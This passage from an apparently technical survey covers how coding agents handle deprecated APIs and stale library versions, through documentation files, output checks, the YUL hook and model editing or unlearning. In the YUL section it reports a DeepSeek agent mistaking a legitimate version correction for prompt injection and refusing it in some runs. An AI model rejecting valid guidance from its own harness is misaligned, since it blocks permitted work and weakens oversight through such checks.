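| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The numbers show how many of the 24 bad citations missing from the record each judge caught. Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with none, and the judges raised no objection at all to most of the answers they missed. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not restore the number caught.

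A warning that the record was incomplete mostly restored them for the three larger models, but it also led to more wrong rejections. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of the 48 amended documents when it had the warning, and none when it relied on the record. Without a record, the judges seem to have relied heavily on resemblance between documents, since every amended document they wrongly rejected had almost the same title as the newer one.

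This small test covered one kind of document, and the judges had abstracts rather than full texts, but its practical lesson is fairly clear. A developer who has a complete record of replacements can look documents up in it directly. If the record has gaps, a judge that relies on it will tend to approve the same outdated citations that the lookup misses.

### Getting an agent to read the guidance

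All of this assumes that the model has a document to consult, but an agent writing routine code may never search for one. Developers commonly deal with this in two ways. An *instruction file*, often named `AGENTS.md`, sits in the project's folder, and the agent reads it at the start of every task. A *skill* is a package of instructions and documentation that the agent opens only when it judges the skill relevant.

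Vercel compared skills with `AGENTS.md` in January 2026, using functions from version 16 of its web framework, Next.js, that were too new to be in the models' training data. According to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, agents passed 53% of the tests without documentation. Adding a skill did not raise the pass rate, because the agents never opened it in 56% of cases. An explicit instruction to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%, and an `AGENTS.md` index of where to find each topic in the documentation raised it to 100%.

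The wording of the instruction also affected performance. Agents told to open the skill first sometimes missed what the project needed, and did worse than agents told to explore the project first.

Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports results from a later run, in March, that covered more agents. All 12 combinations of model and agent did better with the documentation.

| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
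|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% |

With only 21 tasks, GPT-5.4's gain amounts to two tasks. The framework's makers also chose the tasks, and they have an interest in showing that agents work well with it. But a consistent improvement across 12 combinations is hard to attribute to chance.

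Skills can work well when the need for them is obvious. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a test at Google with 117 programming requests involving the company's Gemini API. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old libraries, so the test measured outdated practice more directly than most. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 28.2% to 96.6% when it had a skill for the API, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. Older Gemini models gained much less. Vercel's agents may have ignored their skill because an ordinary web-programming task gives less reason to open one, though the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

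Independent studies of instruction files have been less encouraging. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that the files did not generally raise the share of tasks that agents completed and increased costs by more than 20% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two leading agents, although it could not rule out effects smaller than 10 to 15 points.

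These results are compatible with Vercel's because the tasks differed. Khatri's agents failed mainly at designing and connecting the code, which no instruction file could fix. Vercel's tasks depended on functions that were absent from the models' training data. Gloaguen also found that agents followed the instructions in the files, and concluded that the files are useful for specifying unusual practices. A current rule that contradicts a model's habit is unusual relative to what the model learned in training. A general overview of the project, which many of these files contain, did not help.

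There is little evidence on the newest models. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which covers another web framework, reports success rates of 100% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are encouraging, but they can't show whether the models still need documentation, because there is no comparison between runs with and without it.

Instruction files and skills also go out of date. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update skills by hand, so an old one could eventually do more harm than good. Few people would notice the harm without tests, and in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Schmid said that almost none of the skills in a collection of more than 50,000 published ones had them. Next.js avoids the problem by now installing its documentation together with the framework. From version 16.3, it also adds a note to `AGENTS.md` with instructions for agents to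 consult that documentation and heed deprecation notices. A project pinned to one of these releases gets the documentation for that release, and an upgrade replaces both the framework and its documentation.

### Writing the instruction and measuring its effect

General reminders to use current or secure practices have made little difference in tests so far, whereas PinTrace's lists of specific versions helped a lot. A good instruction therefore specifies both the old practice and its replacement.

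Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (June 2026) recommends writing instructions in the form "do not use X, use Y". Its example is from SharePoint, where a new command, `spfx create`, is replacing an older generator. An agent kept choosing the generator, and even when the user asked for the new tool, it treated the request as imprecise. Microsoft reports that models follow an explicit prohibition more reliably than a recommendation alone, and that combining the two works best. This advice is based on experience, and Microsoft gives no figures for it.

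The advice needs two additions. Ahmed and colleagues' results favour stating when the old practice stopped applying, and the pinned projects and older legal cases show why an instruction should also state its scope. For the least-squares function, an entry could read:

```text
Changed in PyTorch 1.9 (June 2021).
PyTorch 1.9 or later: do not use torch.lstsq(B, A).
Use torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B). The arguments are in the opposite order.
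Example: x = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution
PyTorch 1.2 to 1.8: keep torch.lstsq(B, A).
```

The example and the argument order are there because Liu and colleagues found that this combination helps most with changed functions. The last line protects a project that can't upgrade.

The same form suits rules outside programming. An entry on passwords could tell the model to require a change when there is evidence of a compromise rather than on a schedule, and to apply this rule where the 2025 NIST guidelines govern the organisation; a Queensland agency would need a different entry.

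Microsoft also advises measuring what agents do before writing any instructions. The tester can do this with the neutral, old-style and new-style prompts described earlier, and should run them again with the instruction in place. Some tasks should require the old practice, such as code for PyTorch 1.8, to catch an instruction that makes the model use the new function everywhere. Repeating the baseline whenever the model changes is also useful, because the team can delete the instruction if the new model gets the rule right without it. The model then has less to read on every task, and the team has one fewer instruction that could go out of date.

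## Checking outputs against a current source

A developer can check the model's output without changing the prompt or the weights. A program compares the output with a list of outdated practices, or with a *registry*, the official catalogue from which programmers download packages. Other people keep the list or registry up to date, so the check can catch changes that were missing from the model's training data.

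### Replacing a deprecated call

Wang and colleagues built two such checks, ReplaceAPI and InsertPrompt, from their 145 pairs of old and new functions. Both wait for the model to finish a line of code and then look for a deprecated function in it. Suppose the model writes:

```python
X, _ = torch.lstsq(B, A)
```

ReplaceAPI deletes the old function name and everything after it, then inserts the new name:

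```python
X, _ = torch.linalg.lstsq
```

The model continues from there and supplies new arguments. InsertPrompt adds a comment to the code with an instruction to use the new function instead of the old one. The model then writes the line again, but isn't forced to use the new name.

The table shows how often each method produced the new function, and how often the whole line matched what the original programmer had written.

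| Model | ReplaceAPI, new function | ReplaceAPI, exact match | InsertPrompt, new function | InsertPrompt, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350m | 92.1% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 8.9% |
| CodeGen-6b | 85.2% | 43.5% | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-1.3b | 99.6% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 24.4% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99.5% | 48.1% | 95.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | not possible | not possible | 97.2% | 20.5% |

ReplaceAPI succeeded more than 85% of the time on all six open models. InsertPrompt's success depended much more on how well the model followed instructions. However, every test case came from code that originally used the new function, so the surrounding code already suited it. Neither method was tested in old-style files, where the models used deprecated functions most often.

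ReplaceAPI also has to make the model continue from partway through a line it has written, which GPT-3.5 did not allow. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* still recommends ReplaceAPI for closed models, but the method would work only where the provider lets users supply the beginning of an answer.

### When more than the name has changed

The exact-match rates are much lower than the replacement rates. Some of the lines that don't match may still be correct, since there is often more than one way to write a call, but Wang and colleagues found many wrong arguments and return values. In the least-squares example, the old function returns two values and the new one returns four. ReplaceAPI keeps the `X, _ =` at the start of the line, so the program will fail even if the model gets the arguments right.

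Sometimes the model also alters the name it has just received. After ReplaceAPI inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, one model extended it to `tf.saved_model.load_meta_graph_def()`, which was not a valid call. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* reports that `torch.linalg.eig` could become `torch.linalg.eigvalsh`, a function meant only for symmetric matrices.

That study tested ReplaceAPI on three small open models. The new function appeared in about 98% of the lines, but only 13% to 23% of the lines matched the original in full. Each completion took 1.8 to 3.3 seconds on average, about twice as long as with models whose weights had been edited to avoid the old call, because ReplaceAPI has to run the model again. A code editor also can't show a line as the model writes it, because every line, even a correct one, has to be checked first.

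ReplaceAPI's list has no version numbers either, so in a project pinned to PyTorch 1.8, ReplaceAPI would replace a working call with one that version 1.8 doesn't have.

A second check can catch some mistakes in the regenerated code. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) checked the names in model-written Android code against Google's official specification. They asked two open models to make 51 updates that required more than a name change, and told the models which function to use. The models still got 32 and 36 of the updates wrong, often by inventing a constant or calling a real function on the wrong kind of object.

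The lookup raised no false alarms and found 73% of the invented or misplaced names in one model's code and 90% in the other's. A GPT-5-mini judge found 67% and 56%, and a third to a half of its alarms were false. But the lookup only checks whether a name exists where the model used it. It would miss a deprecated function that still works, so a list of deprecations is still needed.

### Blocking an outdated version before it is saved

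A coding agent runs inside a *harness*, a program that carries out the model's requests to edit files and run commands. Some harnesses support *hooks*, checks that run automatically before the harness carries out a request and can refuse it. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) uses a hook to stop agents from adding stale versions of libraries. It calls a version *stale* if the project's declaration does not resolve to the library's latest release.

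In their example, an agent tries to save a Python dependency file with three entries:

```text
numpy==1.26.4
pandas<3
numpyfast==0.3
```

YUL intercepts the file before it reaches the disk and looks up each entry in PyPI, Python's package registry. The latest numpy is 2.5.4, so the first entry is stale. The second is stale too, because it excludes the latest pandas, 3.0.6. The third package doesn't exist, and an attacker could register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

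YUL refuses to save the file and sends the agent a message with the current numpy version, a suggested range for pandas and a request to replace `numpyfast` with a real package. If the agent decides that numpy is enough, its next attempt could be:

```text
numpy==2.5.4
pandas>=3.0.6,<4.0.0
```

YUL checks this file in the same way and lets the agent save it. It also checks installation commands that name a version, but allows those that don't, such as `npm install react`, because they install the latest release.

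### How often agents chose stale versions

Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 tasks, ten for each of six *ecosystems*, each a language or platform and its packages. They based the tasks on widely downloaded packages but did not name any package in the prompts. One prompt asked for a Python project for "heavy numerical array and matrix computations".

The researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in another harness, OpenCode. Each agent attempted every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for 720 runs in all. The table shows how many runs without YUL declared a stale version, excluding runs in which the agent never added the expected package.

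| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's tests and other routine jobs, accounts for most of the stale versions. It has no package command that looks up the latest release, so the agents typed version numbers from memory. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the overall rates would fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. How often an agent writes stale versions in everyday use therefore depends heavily on which ecosystems it works in.

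In most ecosystems other than Maven, the agents usually ran a command that found the latest version for them. With Maven, looking it up was optional, and Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in only 14. Even a lookup didn't always help, because DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date.

### What the agents did after a block

With YUL installed, Opus first tried to use a stale version in 42 of 144 runs and DeepSeek in 54 of 148. After YUL blocked those attempts, 39 of the 42 Opus runs (93%) and 52 of the 54 DeepSeek runs (96%) ended on the latest release.

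Two of the five failures happened because DeepSeek rejected YUL's correction. The message named releases newer than the model's training data, and DeepSeek flagged it as a possible *prompt injection*, text planted by an attacker to manipulate a model. It did this in 11 runs, once reasoning that "v7 doesn't exist", though it accepted the new version in most of them. Opus never did. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat them as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode presented them as an unexplained error. Clear labelling might therefore prevent some refusals, but the two agents also used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling.

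In two other failures, Opus declared the stale version in a part of a Cargo file that YUL did not read. Because of these gaps, YUL doesn't quite provide the guarantee that Sharma and colleagues claim. According to KTH, their university in Stockholm, an earlier version of YUL also let files through when it couldn't reach the registry. This kept an outage from stopping all work, but stale versions could then get past the check.

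### When the latest release is the wrong one

The fifth failure may not have been a mistake, because Opus kept an older release for compatibility. Both agents sometimes did this. For a Java 7 project, they usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language that still supported Java 7. For a Go task, they chose an older version of a package because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had.

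YUL's scoring counts all such choices as stale and counts a run as a success if the agent drops its choice and switches to the latest release. The success rates may therefore include runs in which YUL overrode a sensible decision. The study did not measure whether the finished programs worked.

Forcing an upgrade can also create a mismatch between the library and the code. Moving from numpy 1.26.4 to 2.5.4 crosses version 2.0, which removed old names such as `np.float_`, and a model trained on code for the older library may keep using them. Security is a strong reason to accept this risk. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* found that 95% of the vulnerable library versions in its data had no release free of known CVEs within the same major version, so a smaller update would not have been enough.

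The newest release can also be malicious. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two harmful versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. If the registry listed one of them as the latest release, a check like YUL would have rejected the safe older version and prompted the agent to install the harmful one.

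Many developers now guard against this with a *cooldown*, a waiting period before they adopt a new release. In a review cited by *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of ten attacks had a window of opportunity of less than a week. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing library updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them had set a cooldown, most often of seven days. In July, Dependabot began to wait three days by default, though security updates still go out immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

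A cooldown helps only if someone discovers the attack before the wait ends. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that it does little against a backdoor that lies dormant longer than that. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait are relying on others to take the risk first. That is partly true, but security researchers and automated scanners can also examine a release during the wait.

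A safer check would choose the newest release that has been public for a few days, has no known serious flaw and runs on the project's version of the language. The waiting period would not apply to a release that fixes a known flaw in the installed version. Sharma and colleagues tested only the simpler rule of always using the latest release.

The safer rule also needs reliable dates. PyPI and npm record when each version was uploaded, but for GitHub Actions, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying code, so a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day wait. The agents also needed the most help with versions in GitHub Actions.

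### Rules that a program can't easily check

Deprecated functions and library versions are easy to check automatically because a program can search for an exact name or compare two version numbers. Most professional standards are written in ordinary language, so someone has to turn them into a test before a program can check them.

Turning written rules into automated checks is difficult even in programming. Android Lint, a tool that scans Android code for problems, has a short description and a working check for each of its rules. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) gave four models the descriptions of 113 rules and asked them to write the checks. With documentation and feedback from failed attempts, the models produced checks that passed the tests for 57% to 85% of the rules. Of the checks that compiled but failed the tests,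 87% missed violations. A developer who relied on such a check could take the lack of warnings as evidence that the code was fine.

The researchers also found that even among 152 rules that Android's developers had already managed to automate, 22 descriptions left out something the tests required. One referred to outside documentation for a naming rule without stating the rule.

Other norms depend on purpose or context. A program can find every use of MD5 but can't easily distinguish the harmless ones. A search for "every 90 days" would find many outdated password policies, but it would also flag a policy against requiring changes every 90 days.

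In medicine, a check for the Korean obesity guidelines would need the patient's waist measurement and other diagnoses as well as the date. Checking whether an answer about probiotics sounds more confident than the latest review supports would be harder still. A language model could judge such cases, but it might have the same outdated knowledge as the model it is checking. In law, as in the Chinese cases, someone first has to decide which date matters.

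## Changing the weights by fine-tuning, editing and unlearning

Adding documents to the prompt and checking the output leave the model's old habit in place, so developers have to do them for every request. Further training can change the habit itself, which removes the need for extra text or a second attempt. But the same weights produce everything else the model writes, so a change aimed at one function can damage the model's use of others.

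Developers can fine-tune a model on chosen examples, *edit* it with a small change to the weights meant to alter one piece of knowledge, or make it *unlearn* something by training it to stop producing that content. These techniques overlap, and the most successful editing method in the main test below is a form of fine-tuning. They differ mainly in how they try to change the model's probabilities.

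### Teach, replace or suppress

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unfinished program that checks whether an object has reached its goal position. A small coding model completed it five times. One completion measured the distance with the deprecated function `torch.norm`, and one used its replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`. The other three compared the positions in other ways, with functions such as `torch.abs` and `torch.isclose`. Each is a plausible way to write the check, though they aren't exactly equivalent.

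The five completions can serve as rough probabilities. The table's other rows are invented examples of how each aim would change those probabilities.

| Aim | `torch.norm` (old) | `torch.linalg.norm` (new) | Other functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Teach the new practice | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Replace old with new | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suppress the old | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

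Let *x* be the code so far. Teaching raises *P*(new | *x*). Because the probabilities sum to one, at least one other must fall, but it need not be *P*(old | *x*). Replacement pushes *P*(old | *x*) towards 0 and *P*(new | *x*) towards 1 in contexts where the model currently writes the old call. Suppression pushes *P*(old | *x*) towards 0 without specifying how the other probabilities change. In the last row, the remaining answers keep their relative proportions.

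Replacement suits a renaming, such as `torch.gels` to `torch.lstsq`, where every old call has one correct successor. It can't help with the deprecated Android functions for which Mahmud and colleagues found no recommended replacement. Suppression also suits the old rule requiring scheduled password changes, because a policy that follows the current NIST standard leaves that requirement out.

### Ten ways to edit a model

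*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* compared ten editing methods on the EDAPIBench benchmark. The benchmark uses Wang and colleagues' 145 pairs of old and newer functions, along with real code that calls the newer ones. The researchers cut each program off just before the call and kept it only if the model wrote the old function in all three attempts. This left 3,378 cases for three coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights.

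A good edit has to meet four criteria:

- *Effectiveness*: the model writes the new function in the code used for the edit.
- *Generalization*: it also does so when GPT-4.1 has reworded that code without changing its meaning.
- *Portability*: it also does so in a different program where it used to write the same old function.
- *Specificity*: it still writes what it wrote before in similar code that involves neither function.

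The table gives scores for the largest of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion weights. The first three columns show how often the new function's name appeared, and the last shows how often the model kept its earlier choice of function.

| Method | Effectiveness | Generalization | Portability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 43.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 85.2% |
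| MALMEN | 53.8% | 48.6% | 42.9% | 61.2% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| A-GRACE | 96.2% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 97.8% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |

ROME and AlphaEdit rewrite the layers thought to store a fact. They are meant for statements with a clear subject and answer, such as who holds an office. The link between a stretch of code and the right function is much looser, which probably explains why both methods did so badly here.

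GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores corrections separately. It applies a correction only when the model's internal activity closely matches its activity on the case the correction came from. The corrections almost never affect unrelated code, but they rarely take effect even on a reworded version of the same code. A-GRACE adds a trained component that recognises rewordings, but it still works poorly on different programs.

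AdaLoRA is a variant of *LoRA*, which saves compute in fine-tuning by freezing the model and training small matrices added to its layers. AdaLoRA trains more parameters in the layers that matter most. Of the existing methods, it was the best at getting the model to use the new function in different programs, but it also changed the function in about half of the unrelated completions.

### Choosing which layers to change

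AdaLoRA-L, the study's own method, tries to limit this damage by editing only some layers. It first measures how strongly each layer affects the new function's name. Let *L* be the loss on the tokens of that name. For a layer with *n* trainable weights *w*₁ to *wₙ*, the importance score is

*S* = (1/*n*) × [(∂*L*/∂*w*₁)² + … + (∂*L*/∂*wₙ*)²]

Each derivative shows how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The researchers average the scores over all the examples of a function, then compare the averages across functions. Layers that score highly for every function presumably do general work, so AdaLoRA-L freezes them. It then edits the layers that score highest for the function in question among the rest. It froze eight of Qwen2.5-Coder's 36 layers and edited another eight.

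| Model | Specificity with AdaLoRA | Specificity with AdaLoRA-L | Relative gain | Unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 49.2% | 88.1% | 79.1% | 99.3% |
| CodeGemma 2B | 51.2% | 85.8% | 67.6% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 55.0% | 80.0% | 45.5% | 86.4% |

The unedited models fall short of 100% because their output varies slightly between runs. The gains are large, but even the improved method changed the function in more than a tenth of Qwen2.5-Coder's unrelated completions. The test was demanding because the researchers picked code that closely resembled the edited code.

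Freezing more of the common layers raised specificity and lowered portability, while editing more layers did the reverse. A high score shows that small changes to a layer would affect the answer, but it doesn't prove that the layer stores knowledge of a function. The improvement shows that selecting layers this way is useful, but the explanation behind the selection could still be wrong.

### The right name with the wrong arguments

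The researchers also checked how often the entire line matched the original programmer's. In the code used for the edit, AdaLoRA-L matched 64% to 92% of lines, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 23% for ReplaceAPI. They conclude that editing is better at producing correct parameters.

That advantage did not extend to different programs, where AdaLoRA-L matched the whole line in 21.4%, 17.1% and 10.3% of cases on the three models, and ReplaceAPI in 22.8%, 22.7% and 14.2%. The high scores in the edited code are unsurprising, because the edit trained the model on exactly those lines. Even if some of the other lines are correct, there is little sign that the model learned to use the new function in general, which is what matters for a change like the one to `torch.lstsq`.

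### Workarounds and repeated edits

Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, tested edited models by running the programs they wrote instead of comparing the programs' text. They invented 140 changes to Python functions and built a test environment in which only the changed versions work. For example, `isinstance(x, int)` had to become `isinstance(int, x)`. No model could have seen these changes in training, so any success must come from the edit. However, real maintainers are unlikely to make such changes, and a model has to overcome a huge number of training examples that use the normal order.

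The study tested seven methods on three models with about 7 billion weights, using problems that the models could solve before the edit. Given five attempts after a single edit, the models solved 23% to 69% of new problems involving the changed function, but many of the successful programs avoided that function. In a stricter comparison, CodeLlama edited with GRACE solved 41% of the problems, 13% by using the changed function correctly and 28% by working around it. On a small set of problems that allowed no workaround, the models solved no more than 20% with any method.

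Chhetri and colleagues treat workarounds as failed edits, which is right when an edit is meant to replace an old call with a particular new one. A workaround should count as a success if the aim is only to get rid of the old call and the program works without it.

Libraries keep changing, so a developer would need to edit a model repeatedly, but most methods broke the model as edits accumulated. MEMIT, a version of ROME designed for many edits at once, left all three models unable to solve any problem, including those unrelated to the changes. One model edited with PMET wrote "defdefdef" over and over. GRACE was the most stable, scoring 52% to 58% on problems involving changed functions and 81% to 95% on the rest. But GRACE hardly applied its corrections to new code in EDAPIBench, so some of that stability may come from changing the model very little.

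This study did not include AdaLoRA-L, but Liu, He and colleagues applied it to the much larger collection of cases they had built for unlearning. The edited models often wrote the new function, with Qwen2.5-Coder doing so in 88% of its completions. But Qwen2.5-Coder's score on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, fell from 51.8% to 4.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder's fell from 57.3% to zero. In the EDAPIBench study, AdaLoRA-L had lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score only from 46.9% to 46.3%. The scale of the editing is the most likely reason for the collapse, although the set-ups also differed, since DeepSeek-Coder scored just 29.9% before editing in the EDAPIBench study.

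### Unlearning the old call

Liu, He and colleagues built the unlearning benchmark MUDAPIBench by sampling five completions for each unfinished program and keeping the program if at least one completion used the old function. The benchmark can therefore include cases like the `torch.norm` example, where the old call is only one of several the model produces. It has more than 7,000 training cases for three models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights, plus a similar number of programs held back for testing.

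The most direct of the eight methods is *Gradient Ascent*, which trains the model to make the old completion less probable. *Gradient Difference* adds a second completion for the model to keep. The researchers took it from the model's own five attempts, choosing one that contained the most frequent function other than the old one. In its simplest form, the loss is

loss = average of log *P*(old | *x*) − average of log *P*(keep | *x*)

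Training lowers this number by making the old completion less probable and the kept one more probable.

Suppose the old call and the kept one, say `torch.abs`, both start with a probability of 0.20, and training damages the model so that both fall to 0.02. Gradient Ascent uses only the first term, which drops from −1.61 to −3.91, so the damage lowers the loss. Under Gradient Difference, the two terms cancel both before and after the damage, so the loss stays at zero. If only the old call falls to 0.02, the loss drops to −2.30.

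The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder. "Other functions kept" is the share of the other functions in the model's original five completions that also appeared in five new completions. The last two columns cover unrelated code and HumanEval.

| Method | Old function | New function | Other functions kept | Unrelated code unchanged | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5% | 19.6% | n/a | n/a | 51.8% |
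| Gradient Ascent | 2.1% | 3.9% | 21.1% | 53.4% | 42.7% |
| Gradient Difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| Random labels | 0.03% | 0.07% | 16.3% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 13.1% | 27.4% | 36.0% | 91.6% | 53.1% |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.8% | 88.0% | 5.1% | 43.0% | 4.3% |

Training on random labels removed the old function almost completely, but it ruined the model. In the `torch.norm` example, four of the model's five completions were empty. After Gradient Difference, two of the five completions used `torch.linalg.norm`, one used `torch.abs`, two made other comparisons, and none used `torch.norm`. After AdaLoRA-L, all five used `torch.linalg.norm`.

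Gradient Difference was the only method that strongly suppressed the old function with little damage elsewhere. It also increased the use of the new function, probably because the completion it trained the model to keep was sometimes the new function itself. It also worked on programs held back from training, where the old function appeared in 5.1% of Qwen2.5-Coder's completions.

The result was less clear on the other two models. Gradient Difference left 85% of StarCoder2's unrelated completions unchanged and 76% of DeepSeek-Coder's. Negative Preference Optimization, which lowers the old completion's probability relative to the original model, left 99.7% and 88% unchanged, but the old function still appeared about 15% and 14% of the time. A developer who cares most about avoiding side effects might prefer this second method.

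The low figures for other functions kept overstate the damage, because even an unchanged model would write different functions in a second set of five samples. StarCoder2 hardly changed on unrelated code with Negative Preference Optimization, yet it scored only 47% on this measure. A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not run the completions, so they can show that the model stopped writing `torch.norm` but not that its replacement code was correct.

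### Functions deprecated after the cutoff

Unlearning was less effective for functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff, which are the ones developers most need to correct. Liu, He and colleagues compared these with functions deprecated before the cutoff. After unlearning with Gradient Difference, StarCoder2 still wrote the old function in 3.5% of completions when the deprecation came before its cutoff and 16.0% when it came after. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 1.7% and 12.2%.

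They suggest that the models had already seen signs of the earlier changes. Text written before the cutoff could include deprecation notices, replacements and declining use of the old call, so unlearning would have reinforced something the model had partly learned. For the later group, every example in the training data showed the function as normal practice. The results for the new functions fit this account on one model, StarCoder2. It used the replacement in 15.4% of completions for the earlier group but 2.3% for the later one, as expected if it had hardly seen the later replacements. On DeepSeek-Coder, the difference was small (19.7% against 17.4%).

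The later groups contained only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder, so something else about those functions could explain the gap. The library alone can make a large difference. On held-back programs, the old SciPy functions still appeared in 14% to 21% of completions after Gradient Difference, and the old TensorFlow functions in less than 3%. In EDAPIBench, changes made after the cutoff were only slightly harder to carry into different programs, but that comparison covered just six functions.

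Even complete suppression would not tell a model about a replacement it has never seen, so someone still has to supply it.

### Training a model to use documentation

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's use of the documentation it receives. Using their benchmark, *NovelAPIBench*, Liu and colleagues found that usage examples help most in a prompt. They also trained a 7-billion-weight model on tasks for about 80% of the benchmark's functions and tested it on 348 tasks involving the others. They trained one version with ordinary fine-tuning and another with RAFT, a method for models that work from retrieved documents.

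| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |
| MEMIT (editing) | 1.7% | 72.1% |
| AlphaEdit with LoRA (editing) | 1.1% | 75.6% |

Without documentation, training made almost no difference. The test used only functions that were absent from the training tasks, so no method could have taught the model their names and parameters. The result therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning can teach a function. The useful result is in the second column, where training on some functions made the model better at following documentation for others.

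Before fine-tuning, the model ignored the function in the documentation and wrote its own version in 6.9% of the tasks. Both forms of fine-tuning reduced this to 0.3%. RAFT also corrected 24 of the 37 failures in which the model had called the right function but made a mistake in the surrounding code. The editing methods brought no statistically significant improvement, which is unsurprising because they are designed to change individual pieces of knowledge.

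This kind of training is useful for a library that changes often. A developer can train the model once to use documentation well and then replace the documentation with each release, instead of retraining the model for every new parameter.

### Contrasting current and mistaken medical advice

In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model on cancer guidelines from the American National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). They showed the model current recommendations and asked whether each was correct. When it rejected one, they recorded the answer it preferred and had it explain the clinical difference. The training cases contrasted current advice with the model's mistaken answer, which may or may not have come from an older guideline.

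They turned the same material into four kinds of exercise, including short-answer and fill-in-the-blank questions. The most successful was the *extended matching question*, a format from medical exams in which the model matches each of several patients to the right answer from a single list. The model was tested on staging 1,992 real cancer cases, which means determining how large the tumour is and how far it has spread. A separate test, HealthBench Professional, used questions from working clinicians to check for damage to general medical ability.

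| Method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Retrieval, no training | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

All the exercises improved staging, but only extended matching greatly improved the reasoning. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the shared list, which makes the model distinguish between similar recommendations for different patients. Editing with AlphaEdit barely improved staging and cut the HealthBench score by about two thirds.

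Much of the gain may come from extra practice with cancer cases rather than from correcting outdated knowledge. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points, from 54.5% to 62.4%, on cases where staging rules had changed often, and by 6.3 points on cases where they had changed less. Practice alone would also improve accuracy on both. A comparison with training on unchanged recommendations would help to separate the two effects.

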